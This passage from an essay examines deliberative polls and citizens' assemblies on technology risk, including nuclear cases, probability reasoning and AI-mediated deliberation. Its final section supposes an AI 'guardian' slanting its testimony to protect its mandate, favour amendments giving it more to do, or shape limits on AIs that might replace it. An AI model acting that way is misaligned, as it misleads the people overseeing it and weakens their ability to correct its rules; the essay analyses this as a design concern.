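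On another question, participants came to want a looser rule. The share of Americans who thought a chatbot should say in every reply that it is a bot fell from 34% to 19%, and the Spanish share fell from 22% to 6%. Many now preferred occasional reminders. So deliberation didn't make people consistently more or less cautious about technology.

Most opinions hardly changed. Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in four countries. Of the 144 comparisons, 30 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. Support for an amendment might well be about the same after deliberation as before, but they point out that an opinion which survives the counterarguments is also worth knowing about.

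Meta's 2024 forum, which also had more than 1,000 participants, was about AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Its two questions were how agents should offer proactive, personalised experiences and how agents and users should interact, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*.

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a forum on AI agents. The six companies involved were Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft (Meta, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, 2026). According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes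 an action. People might similarly accept an exemption from a technology limit if it had strict conditions, even if they would refuse to repeal the limit outright.

A poll in October 2025 came closer to testing a law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. The control groups had 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. A sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so only very large differences could be detected in the Colorado group. The lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* covers a poll it ran in Taiwan on using AI to make information more trustworthy.

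### Knowing more and judging better

People who do better on a quiz have evidently paid attention, but their later opinion could still be worse than their earlier one. Someone may learn what a hallucination is without knowing how much harm one could do. Fishkin and colleagues offer deliberation as a way to clarify what the public wants when it has good information and has heard the other side, and they don't claim that it finds the right answer.

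This is a good defence on questions of values, such as whether a chatbot should tell people that it is using their old conversations. It is weaker for the virus exemption, which depends on how likely a disaster is, because a well-briefed majority could misjudge that likelihood. Polls about chatbots can't show how often that would happen. South Korea's 2017 poll on two unfinished nuclear reactors is a closer analogy.

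There is some evidence that people in Dallas weighed the drawbacks of proposals and didn't only follow their sympathies. Democrats became less supportive of some expensive proposals, partly because they worried about the national debt, and of the $15 minimum wage, partly because a single national figure would not reflect local differences. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) calculate that participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four subjects.

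None of this rules out the possibility that members follow the most fluent speaker. Averages for the whole sample can't show whether this happens, because the effects of persuasive speakers in different groups may cancel out. But organisers assign people to groups at random and give every group the same briefing, so if fluent speakers had a large influence, some groups would end up much further apart than chance would explain. Researchers could measure this in any large poll.

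### The people who stayed at home

For the 2023 forum, the polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people from panels that anyone can join, and a third said they were interested in taking part. Organisers invited 3,974 of those interested, and 39% took part, so participants made up less than a tenth of the people first interviewed. Of those assigned to the control group, who only had to answer another survey, 74% did so. The participants may therefore have been keener on discussion than the controls, even though both groups had said they were interested.

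Chang and colleagues reply that the two groups had similar opinions to begin with. That is broadly true in Brazil, Spain and the United States, but in Germany the groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals. The largest German effect in the forum was about one point, towards chatbots that rely mainly on sources from the user's own country. Participants started 0.7 points below the controls and rose by 0.48, while the controls fell by 0.53. More than half of the measured effect therefore came from the controls, who hadn't deliberated.

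In the America in One Room poll, participants and controls did about equally well on five of seven questions of general political knowledge. Before the event, they were also about equally willing to believe that their opponents had good reasons. These similarities are reassuring, but they can't show how the people who refused would have responded to deliberation. If the 61% who didn't take part in Meta's forum would never have changed their minds, a ten-point shift among participants would be only about four points among everyone invited. People unwilling to spend a weekend discussing viruses could still vote on the exemption.

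### What the sponsor leaves out

Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, and the proposals covered only how chatbots should behave, not whether companies should release them at all or who should regulate them. After the forum, the share of participants who thought AI's impact was positive was between four and nine percentage points higher in every country, and more of them had tried a chatbot. Chang and colleagues report both changes without comparing them with the control group. A sceptic could say that the forum served as advertising for Meta, which helped to organise it and had chatbots to promote.

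The briefing seems to have been reasonably balanced on the questions it covered. An outside committee vetted it and supplied many of the experts. Participants turned against the secret use of their conversations, a practice a chatbot company might have found useful, and the share of Americans who agreed that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose from 57% to 69%.

However, a committee that checks the briefing can't make up for a question the sponsor left out. America in One Room did better on this, because its topics came largely from an earlier survey of what the public wanted candidates to discuss. Suppose the company that built a guardian paid for a poll offering three versions of the virus exemption. Participants might study all three carefully and choose the best without ever being able to say that they wanted no exemption. An independent body should therefore set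 the questions, and every poll should include the option of leaving the limit unchanged.

### Reading alone or talking together

If a control group gets neither a briefing nor a discussion, researchers can't tell which of the two made the difference. *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2017 experiment that separated them. The researchers randomly assigned several hundred constituents of two American senators to consider immigration reform in different ways. Some discussed the issue online in groups. Others worked through a questionnaire alone, watching the same videos and facing the same trade-offs. The rest had access to the same information but could skip it.

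Thinking on their own helped people more than just having the information, and group discussion had an overall effect almost twice as large. Minozzi and colleagues found little evidence that discussion was less valuable for women, people with less education or people who dislike conflict.

But that overall effect is an average over dozens of survey questions on topics such as knowledge, emotions, satisfaction and whether people felt they had changed their minds. It doesn't show that a group would judge a policy differently from people who had studied it alone. The earlier evidence on that question is mixed. Minozzi and colleagues cite Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer's study of a citizens' jury, in which attitudes changed most before the formal deliberation began. Fishkin and colleagues cite other experiments in which people who received only information changed their opinions little or not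 at all.

If participants change their minds mainly because of what they read, the authorities could send every voter the briefing on the virus exemption before ratification, and the public might come to roughly the same view as the sample. But if discussion causes most of the change, sending the briefing would do little, and the sample's opinion would remain far from the electorate's.

### Ten months later

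The Dallas participants returned home during a bitter presidential campaign. By July 2020, ten months after the event, their policy opinions had moved a long way back towards where they started. Fishkin and colleagues say that the long-term effects on those opinions "appear to wash out" compared with the control group.

Voting was different. In October 2020, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, while the controls preferred him by only four. Dropout from the study doesn't seem to explain the gap. Participants were also following the campaign more closely and had become better informed about politics, which the researchers call a civic awakening. The size of the gap is still puzzling, because Biden's share was about 12 points higher among participants and the researchers could trace only about two of those points to opinions that had changed over the weekend.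 One should be careful about relying on the rest until another poll finds something similar. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, have since studied whether automated discussions among much larger numbers of people can also influence how they vote.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that a deliberative poll still works as a consultation even if the policy opinions fade afterwards. It is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, and memories naturally fade once people return to their usual friends and news. This seems right for a decision due in the next few weeks, but it is less reassuring for an amendment that a guardian might enforce for decades on people who had changed their minds within a year.

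Founders could deal with this by repeating the poll a few years later with new people. If the second sample started with the public's ordinary opinions and moved to the same conclusion, informed opinion would be stable even though individuals forget. If it moved the other way, perhaps because new vaccines had made the research less useful, that would be a good reason to hold another vote.

### Polling an amendment before the vote

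A deliberative poll would be most useful after an assembly has written an amendment and before voters decide whether to ratify it. Half the sample could study an exemption for "strains that cannot reproduce outside a laboratory culture", and the other half a version that a council of governments had changed to "strains of low risk". With 500 people in each half, organisers could reliably detect a difference in support of about nine percentage points or more. They would then know before the vote whether the council's wording had greatly reduced support for the amendment.

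A large rise in support doesn't always mean that many people have changed sides. In the 2023 forum, the share of Germans who thought that chatbots meant for information should be predictable rose from 63% to 75%, but opposition only fell from 10.4% to 9.7%, while the share who didn't know fell from 14% to 3%. If only those with an opinion had voted, the proposal would have won 86% of the vote before deliberation and 89% after it. Americans' support on the question about past conversations changed less, falling by ten points, but this would have reversed the result. Among those who took a side, 55% were in favour before deliberation and 40% after it.

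A deliberative poll also wouldn't predict the referendum result. Republican support for the trade agreement rose from 23% before the weekend in Dallas to 62% after it, but almost all Republican voters had not taken part in the deliberation. An exemption could have just as much support in a deliberative poll and still lose the referendum heavily. Lafont would see the gap as a reason to start a public debate, and campaigners could use it for that. Letting the poll replace the vote would be much harder to justify, since the new limit would bind everyone else for as long as it bound the people in the sample.

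A supermajority rule makes sampling error more important. If 63% of a sample of 500 supported the exemption, the true figure could be below 60%, because the margin of error is about four points, compared with about two for a sample of 2,000. Organisers should also ask participants separately how likely they think a disaster is and how large a chance they would accept, because a single rating from 0 to 10 would mix the two.

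## Can lay people judge a catastrophic technical risk?

To vote sensibly on the hypothetical exemption from the virus ban, people have to judge how likely the twelve laboratories are to cause a disaster, how bad it would be, and how much risk the vaccines are worth. Experts know far more than lay people about some of these questions but no more about others. No citizens' assembly has decided whether to allow a technology that could kill millions of people, so the evidence comes by analogy from nuclear power, genome editing and a few smaller experiments, and from mathematical results about how groups decide.

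### What expertise adds

Experts are most useful for estimating the likelihood of an accident when that kind of accident has happened often enough to count. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have melted down (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. Anyone can calculate that rate, but it takes an engineer to judge how much newer designs have improved on it.

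An unprecedented disaster has no such record, and only a very long period without a disaster can show that the risk is low. If something has run for *n* years without a disaster, one can be 95% confident only that the annual chance is below about 3/*n*. In three decades the twelve laboratories would accumulate 360 laboratory-years, so a perfect record would only rule out annual risks above 3/360, or about 0.8% per laboratory. They would need 2,500 years without a disaster to show from experience alone that the annual risk per laboratory is below 1 in 10,000. Until then, virologists would have to reason from minor accidents, animal experiments and the biology of the strains. Their reasoning is valuable, but nobody can score it as they would a weather forecast, because a virologist who puts a risk at 1 in 10,000 will probably never learn whether that was right.

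To judge severity, an epidemiologist can estimate how fast a virus would spread and what share of patients it would kill. The death toll also depends on whether people would obey a lockdown and whether hospitals would cope, and a nurse or a lorry driver may know things about these questions that a virologist doesn't.

Expertise helps least in deciding how much risk is acceptable, and this is the decision Xiyue would give to an assembly. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* asks whose values technocrats would use if they alone decided whether to finish two nuclear reactors.

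### Estimates that differ by a factor of millions

The invented ban has a real counterpart. The virologist Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam produced a strain of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated that each laboratory-year of such work had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, which might kill between two million and 1.4 billion people. Fouchier replied in 2015, calculating that the Rotterdam laboratory would have such an accident less than once in 33 billion years.

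The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. In 360 laboratory-years, the first implies a 3.5% to 30% chance of a pandemic, and the second a chance of about one in 90 million. Much of the gap comes from how they account for precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby started from recorded infections in American high-containment laboratories, whereas Fouchier lowered his estimate to account for specific measures in Rotterdam, such as vaccinating staff. Lay people can follow this difference and ask what happens when somebody skips a step, but they can't settle the argument.

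Lay people may not need to judge the risk themselves. Suppose a similar dispute arose over the twelve laboratories, and a member thought there was only a one in ten chance that the pessimists' lower figure, 3.5%, was right. The overall chance of a disaster would then be about 0.35%. In the earlier example, the exemption stopped saving lives on average once the chance went above 0.25%, so this member should vote no, despite believing that the optimist is probably right. The organisers should therefore ask members how much weight each estimate deserves. If they asked which expert to believe, nearly everyone might choose the optimist, and the exemption would go through.

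Experts disagree about AI as well. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on short-term predictions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Telling an assembly to defer to experts would be of little use here, because it would first have to decide which ones.

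### South Korea's two reactors

President Moon Jae-in took office in May 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power, and that summer work stopped on reactors 5 and 6 at Shin-Gori (also spelled Shin-Kori). Jung (2017) reported in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* that the builders had already spent 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion) and that the project was about 30% complete. Many people objected to the halt, and Moon agreed to let a deliberative poll decide whether construction should resume. The government promised to follow the result "no matter what."

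According to Participedia, organisers surveyed 20,000 people and drew 500 from the 5,981 who were willing to take part, matching them to the population on age, gender and initial opinion of the reactors. Of these, 471 stayed to the end. Before meeting, participants had 15 days to study a 70-page sourcebook and could also watch 11 online lectures. Supporters and opponents each wrote a chapter of the sourcebook, and half the copies printed the two chapters in reverse order. Nuclear experts checked the numbers in those chapters but not the arguments. The participants then met for three days in groups of nine or ten. Many complained that an hour per session was too short, especially since they spent much of it agreeing on questions for the two sides.

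In the final survey, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% to abandon them. But World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* reports that 53.2% wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, against 35.5% for the current level and 9.7% for more. Neither a general fear of nuclear power nor a general liking for it would explain both results, so a good number of participants evidently judged the two partly built reactors separately from the next twenty years of energy policy. Moon accepted both recommendations, although the first broke a campaign pledge, and construction resumed. The second was followed until 2022, when a new government dropped the nuclear phase-out.

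*Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) found that the number of undecided participants fell from about 130 to about 13 over the three days. Those who cared more about a stable and cheap electricity supply tended to vote for finishing the reactors, and those who cared more about safety and the environment tended to vote against. Participants' ratings of how much these things mattered hardly changed. So the undecided were probably working out what the reactors would mean for the values they already had, rather than acquiring new ones. Kim and colleagues worked at a graduate school for the nuclear industry, but this finding doesn't obviously favour either side.

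Nobody can say whether the participants judged the danger correctly. Jung reports that the reactors should run until 2082, but even a clean record until then would prove little, because a reactor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster would most likely avoid one anyway. The participants' judgments show signs of ordinary human error. *Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) argues that some answers in the final survey showed recency bias, the habit of giving too much weight to what one heard last. The 1.6 trillion won already spent may also have influenced participants more than it should have, since the money was gone whatever they decided. Some critics suspected pressure toward cancelling the reactors, because the government had halted the work before asking.

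A senior official of the Korea Nuclear Society credited accurate information with easing participants' worries, but information does not always make people less afraid of a technology. Matsui (2020) compares the Korean poll with one that the Japanese government held in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident, on how much nuclear power Japan should use by 2030. According to PA Times' *Energy Solutions*, support for using no nuclear power rose from 32.6% to 41.1% after the Japanese participants read the briefing, and to 46.7% after they met. The two results conflict less than they seem to, since the Koreans also wanted less nuclear power in the long run.

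### South Australia's waste store

In May 2016 the Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission, led by the retired rear admiral Kevin Scarce, advised South Australia to pursue storing other countries' nuclear waste. The commission considered the risks manageable and public consent fundamental. It estimated that over 120 years the facility could earn more than 100 billion Australian dollars above its costs, or $51 billion after discounting future income at 4% a year.

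South Australia's premier, Jay Weatherill, put the nuclear waste disposal plan to a citizens' jury. A first jury of 52 people chose the topics, and 328 people attended the final sessions over three weekends. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* reports that two thirds didn't want to pursue the plan "under any circumstances". Their reasons were that they had too little information to say yes, Aboriginal communities had not consented, and they didn't believe the economic case.

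None of these reasons is that the waste would leak, so the vote is poor evidence that lay people panic about radiation, though some jurors may well have worried about it. The second reason has little to do with technical judgement, and the commission had also said that a community would have to consent before hosting the store.

Distrust contributed to the other two reasons, and the government caused a good deal of it. *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* (Carson, 2017) reviews the project for the newDemocracy Foundation, which oversaw it. The foundation had advised the government not to promote a particular outcome to the public, but much of the official publicity did. Jurors brought examples of this publicity to the sessions as proof that the government had already decided. On the first day, jurors wanted to know what the state would build, a stadium-sized concrete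 bunker several hundred metres underground, but speakers explained how the commission had worked. Some opponents of the plan began wearing red dots on their name tags to show that they wouldn't change their minds. The organisers recorded about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated.

The choice of witnesses made things worse. Manning (2016), in *Inside the ‘chaos’ and ‘bias’ of the citizens’ jury*, describes tired jurors voting with stickers on a list of 200 names, 40 of them without biographical notes. A committee of 12 organisations had supplied the other 160, and five of those organisations opposed the plan while only a couple supported it. The vote produced no economist who could explain the commission's financial model. The organisers then invited the chair of its economic advisory committee, who had 12 minutes to speak. Economists who opposed the plan had over 100 minutes that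 day. Manning was a witness who wanted the state to keep investigating the plan, so this is one side's account. But Heard (2016), in *Flawed jury process stacked the witness list*, makes the same complaint about the economists and says that an economist on the other side had acknowledged it.

Other jurors thought the organisers favoured the plan. Equality by Lot's *Testimonies of bias by members of the 2016 SA Nuclear Waste Jury* (2018) reports complaints that the organisers had tried to control the choice of witnesses and then suppress objections. These opposite accusations don't prove that the process was fair, because the official publicity could have favoured one side and the witness list the other.

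Distrust was probably a major cause of the result and may have decided it. Two thirds of jurors opposed the plan, so a majority in favor would have required roughly one opponent in four to change sides. That many might well have done so if they had trusted the figures. However, "under any circumstances" is strong language, and nobody asked jurors how they would have voted on better evidence.

Some jurors rejected the financial model because of the one-sided brochures, and that wasn't obviously a mistake. Jurors couldn't check a model covering 120 years, so they had to judge the people who presented it, and one-sided brochures are a reason to be wary. But the brochures came from a government agency and the model from the commission's consultants, so these jurors were judging the commission by the agency's conduct. On the other hand, Manning says the commission had itself called for more economic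 analysis.

| | South Korea, 2017 | South Australia, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Finish two partly built reactors? | Pursue a store for foreign nuclear waste? |
| What the government seemed to want | No | Yes |
| Lottery matched on prior opinion | Yes | No |
| Source of the arguments | A chapter and lectures from each side | Witnesses, mostly chosen by jurors |
| Answer | Yes, 59.5% | No, two thirds |
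| What followed | Construction resumed within weeks | The premier declared the plan dead seven months later |

Both groups disagreed with the government that had convened them. Carson thinks the Australian project should have taken two years rather than six months, but haste can't be the whole explanation, because the Korean deliberation took only three months. It probably mattered more that each Korean camp had written its own case, so the losers could less easily say that nobody had heard them. After the jury's vote, Premier Weatherill promised a referendum on the waste store (World Nuclear News, *Discussions to continue on South Australian waste disposal*). By June 2017 he had given up, and blamed the lack of support from both main parties (InDaily, *There’s no foreseeable opportunity for this*).

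### Embryos, asteroids and a cooler planet

Nuclear accidents are terrible but local. A few other deliberations have dealt with technologies whose effects would spread further or be harder to undo. A change to an embryo's genes, for instance, can pass to every later generation.

In September 2022, a British jury spent four days on whether there were any circumstances in which the government should consider letting doctors edit the genes of embryos for serious conditions (Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023)). The jurors said yes by 17 to 4, according to Wellcome Connecting Science's *UK citizens jury on genome editing*, and some began to call the procedure a treatment. They voted only on whether the government should *consider* a change. University of Cambridge's *Should we allow genome editing of human embryos?* reports that hereditary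 disease had affected all of their lives, so they weren't a cross-section of the public. Knowing what the diseases were like helped them judge how much risk was worth taking, but someone with no such illness in the family might have been more worried about the side effects.

The jury in an Australian project discussed the conditions under which human genome editing might be acceptable, according to *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy*. That is closer to the question an assembly would face when drafting an exemption. Some scholars have also proposed a global assembly, whose members would meet for a week or more, but *Anticipation in the biosciences and the human right to science* described it in 2024 as not yet implemented.

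In 2014 NASA supported day-long forums in Phoenix and Boston on finding asteroids and deflecting any that threatened the Earth. Lay people had an easier task there than they would with the virus ban. Astronomers can use craters and telescope surveys to estimate how often asteroids strike, so the participants could concentrate on what was worth paying for.

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight away, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon et al., 2013) reports on British workshops about a proposed test that would spray water from a long pipe held up by a balloon. Almost all the participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with ever using the technology. They evidently distinguished a harmless experiment from what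 it might lead to. A guardian's mandate would need the same distinction, since a limit could forbid using a technology and still allow small tests.

Lay groups deliberating on AI have mostly considered everyday uses. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two juries that weighed how accurate a system should be against how well it can explain itself, and argues that juries work especially well when a question involves a trade-off between values. In Snohomish County, Washington State, 40 residents chosen by lottery spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. They discussed bias, accuracy and the environmental cost of data centres, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations (New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*). Mistakes in such uses can be corrected, since a county can withdraw a chatbot that turns out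 badly. As of late 2026, no assembly chosen by lot appears to have made the risk of an AI catastrophe its main question.

### When a majority knows more than its members

The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority can be far more reliable than the people in it. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each of *n* members independently picks the correct one with probability *p*. If *n* is odd, the chance that the majority is right is

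P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

An assembly of 101 people who are each right 60% of the time will reach the right answer by majority vote about 98% of the time, as will a panel of nine experts who are each right 80% of the time. On these assumptions, a large group of moderately competent people can match a small group of very competent ones. But if each of the 101 is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding members lowers that figure further.

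When disasters are rare, the accuracy of people's predictions can be a misleading measure of their judgment. If a technology has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, someone who always predicts that nothing will happen is right 99% of the time. An assembly of such people would have an excellent record until the catastrophe, despite having approved every reckless exemption. It is more useful to ask whether they can tell if the risk is below the break-even probability, at which the expected harm of an exemption equals its expected benefit. Neither lay people nor experts are guaranteed to do better than a coin toss at this.

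Members who have all read the same briefing aren't independent either. Suppose a sound briefing leaves each member with a 64% chance of being right, a misleading one leaves each with a 24% chance, and one briefing in ten is misleading. The average member is still right 60% of the time, because

0.9 × 64% + 0.1 × 24% = 60%

But the majority is now right only about 90% of the time, since it is almost always wrong when the briefing is. An assembly of a million would do no better. Experts who trained in the same field and read the same journals have this problem too. If an assembly is deciding a question of fact, paying a second team to check the briefing would probably do more good than paying for another hundred seats.

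### Very small numbers

Condorcet's theorem works against a group when most members make the same mistake, as people tend to do with small probabilities. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told people about a chemical plant whose chance of a deadly accident was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one figure, and the groups rated the plant as about equally risky despite the hundredfold difference. People needed detailed comparisons with other risks before they could tell the figures apart.

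The way a risk is presented also affects professionals' judgments. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient who might become violent. About a fifth refused when the risk was given as a 20% chance, but about two fifths refused when the same risk was given as 20 out of every 100 similar patients becoming violent.

Technical knowledge doesn't guarantee a sensible estimate either. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight. Managers, who had access to the engineers but also had a launch schedule to keep, put it at 1 in 100,000. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

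Psychologists have found that people often give a rare outcome too much weight when they read a description of it, and too little when they learn the odds by repeated trial, because most of them seldom or never see it happen. An assembly hearing vivid testimony about pandemics might therefore exaggerate the danger of the twelve laboratories, while a virologist who has worked in one for 20 years without an accident might underestimate it. If so, the lay members and the virologists would err in opposite directions, which is some reason to involve both.

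Organisers can reduce these errors by stating every risk out of the same total and comparing it with a familiar one. For example, a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is close to an American's chance of dying in a road accident. This comparison helps people understand how likely a catastrophe is, but not how bad it would be if it killed 20 million people at once.

### Does a variety of minds beat ability?

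The case for lay judgement made most prominently by Hélène Landemore relies on a different theorem. *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*, by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), begins with a simulation of 2,000 points around a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver has three step sizes, such as 2, 7 and 11, and jumps ahead by one of them whenever that leads to a higher value. It stops when none does. In a group, the next solver continues from where the last one stopped. A group of ten randomly chosen solvers reached an average value of about 94.5, while a group of the ten that did best alone reached about 92.6. The best solvers tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places.

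The theorem generalises this. It assumes that

1. all solvers agree on which solutions are better and recognise an improvement when they find one;
2. no single solver always finds the best solution;
3. whenever a group is short of the best solution, some kind of solver can improve on it.

In a very large pool of solvers, a big enough random group will contain every kind, so by the third assumption it never gets stuck. The top performers will all be copies of the single best kind, which by the second assumption sometimes gets stuck, so the random group does better than they do.

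In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Landemore applies the result to politics. She argues that because nobody can know beforehand which perspectives a political problem will require, including many people, or a random sample of them, is likely to work better than choosing the cleverest. On this view, a lottery helps find good answers as well as distributing seats fairly.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem has very little content. The published version contained an error, and once that is corrected, the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. A group that always includes someone who can improve a poor answer will beat a group of clones who sometimes can't. Thompson denied that this tells us anything about real committees. Her criticism of the theorem is right, but variety may still help for other reasons.

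The simulation is limited because the values around the circle are random, so a solver that does well on one circle has no special advantage on the next. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim and colleagues (2019) found that the best performers could beat random groups when the values changed more smoothly and skill carried over from one problem to another. Virology is surely closer to this second case, since someone who has studied one respiratory virus knows a lot about the next.

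For a guardian's mandate, the first assumption matters most. Members of an assembly don't all want the same thing, and they often can't recognise an improvement, though this depends on what they are looking for. If a cleaner points out that the draft exemption has no rules for the people who empty the laboratory's bins, everyone can see the gap and fix it. But the members' varied experience gives them no way of telling whether somebody is right to suggest that a crippled strain could recover after 40 generations. A mixed assembly is therefore likely to be better at finding what a draft has left out than at estimating how dangerous the strain is.

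## Who informs the assembly when an AI enforces the rules?

Members who can't judge for themselves whether a crippled strain would recover have to rely on what others tell them. Every citizens' assembly depends in this way on whoever frames its question, chooses its witnesses and writes its briefings. An AI guardian could also be one of the assembly's sources. No assembly has ever heard from one, so the evidence comes by analogy from ordinary assemblies and chatbot experiments.

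### The question, the witnesses and the briefing

The wording of a question can change an assembly's answer. If organisers ask whether the guardian should ever permit research on the banned viruses, members need only imagine one safe laboratory to say yes. The same members, with the same opinions, might say no if asked whether twelve named laboratories should open next year. The usual safeguard is to let members reword the question or add to it. Ireland's first convention could do this, but its successor couldn't.

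An advisory group of supporters and opponents often agrees the list of witnesses, but whoever appoints the group decides which sides are represented. A group of six vaccine researchers and six biosafety specialists looks balanced but might include nobody who objects to altering viruses at all. Equal time can also mislead, because if 95 in 100 virologists think a strain is safe, hearing one witness from each side makes the profession look evenly split. Members can correct some of this by calling their own witnesses, though they can only ask for kinds of expertise they have heard of. In South Australia, the witness list became a reason for distrust.

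The order of arguments in a briefing can influence members, so South Korea's organisers reversed it in half their sourcebooks. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues point out in the DemocracyNext paper *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (2026) that information packs are often long and text-heavy, and that people with more time and education are more likely to read them. Publishing the materials lets outsiders find mistakes before the vote, except in details that are too dangerous to publish.

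All these safeguards assume that somebody outside the process knows enough to contradict a misleading expert.

### A witness with no rival

The hypothetical virus ban forbids the experiments that might show it to be unnecessary. After fifteen years, human virologists would have only old data, while the guardian might have kept studying the strains to detect them. If the guardian testified that a crippled strain recovers after 40 generations, nobody could lawfully repeat the experiments to check. The advisory group could still invite a sceptical virologist, who could question the finding but would have little evidence against it.

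The guardian would also be testifying about its own mandate, which could bias its testimony even if it isn't malicious. If its goal is to enforce the ban, it may argue against an exemption as part of enforcing the ban. A guardian whose goal is to enforce whatever the mandate contains has less reason to take sides, but it might still favour rules that are easy to enforce or amendments that give it more to do.

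Testimony is informative only if the witness would have said something different had the facts been different. Suppose members think there is a 10% chance that the strain is dangerous. A good and honest witness would call it dangerous in 95% of cases where it is and in 5% of cases where it isn't. On hearing "dangerous" from that witness, members should raise their estimate to

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 68%

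A witness that automatically defends the ban might say "dangerous" in 90% of the safe cases too. The same testimony should raise members' estimate of the probability of danger only from 10% to about 10.5%, however much virology the witness knows. Members would have no record to show them which kind of witness they had.

There is a little evidence that AI systems favor one side on questions about AI. Dolan (2026) reports in *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* that language models such as GPT-4 are far more optimistic than people about the creation of human-level AI. The finding doesn't cover viruses, and the models may have picked up the optimism from their training. But a guardian's mandate would probably include limits on building other AIs, and Goertzel's Nanny would eventually have to hand over power to another AI. An assembly reviewing those limits would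 be asking the guardian about AIs that might replace it.

If the assembly refused to hear from the AI that enforces the rules, it might lose the best evidence available. It makes more sense to ask what happens when AI systems take part in deliberation, and how much they can persuade people.

### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

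1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model wrote many candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the candidates, and the system combined those predictions as if counting votes in an election.
4. The group ranked the leading candidates for real and wrote criticisms of the winner.
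5. The system wrote revised statements, and the group ranked those.

For comparison, the researchers trained one person in each of 75 other groups as a mediator and promised that person a bonus. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals, so this is a modest result for the machine. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after AI mediation, and not at all when people only read one another's opinions. However, opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that much of the convergence came from the procedure itself.

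Minorities made up 29% of each group on average. Their views received 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms.

The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The team found no significant link between the side the machine's statements favoured and the direction in which groups moved. But the estimate was in the direction of the machine's influence, so a small effect remains possible.

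This assembly had no expert witnesses, and the machine can't check facts. If everyone in a group wrongly believed that a crippled strain could never recover, the machine would write a clear, popular statement based on that mistake. The machine also chose which wordings people saw. In an assembly on the mandate, choosing the wordings is a large part of the power to propose amendments, so the guardian should not also be the mediator.

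### After the experiments

Some of the same team have since considered much larger groups in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They ask how anyone could check an AI's summary of 1,000 opinions, and worry that it might be bland or rest on opinions nobody expressed. They suggest dividing people into 100 virtual tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and then merging the statements in two further stages. People could inspect the text at every stage.

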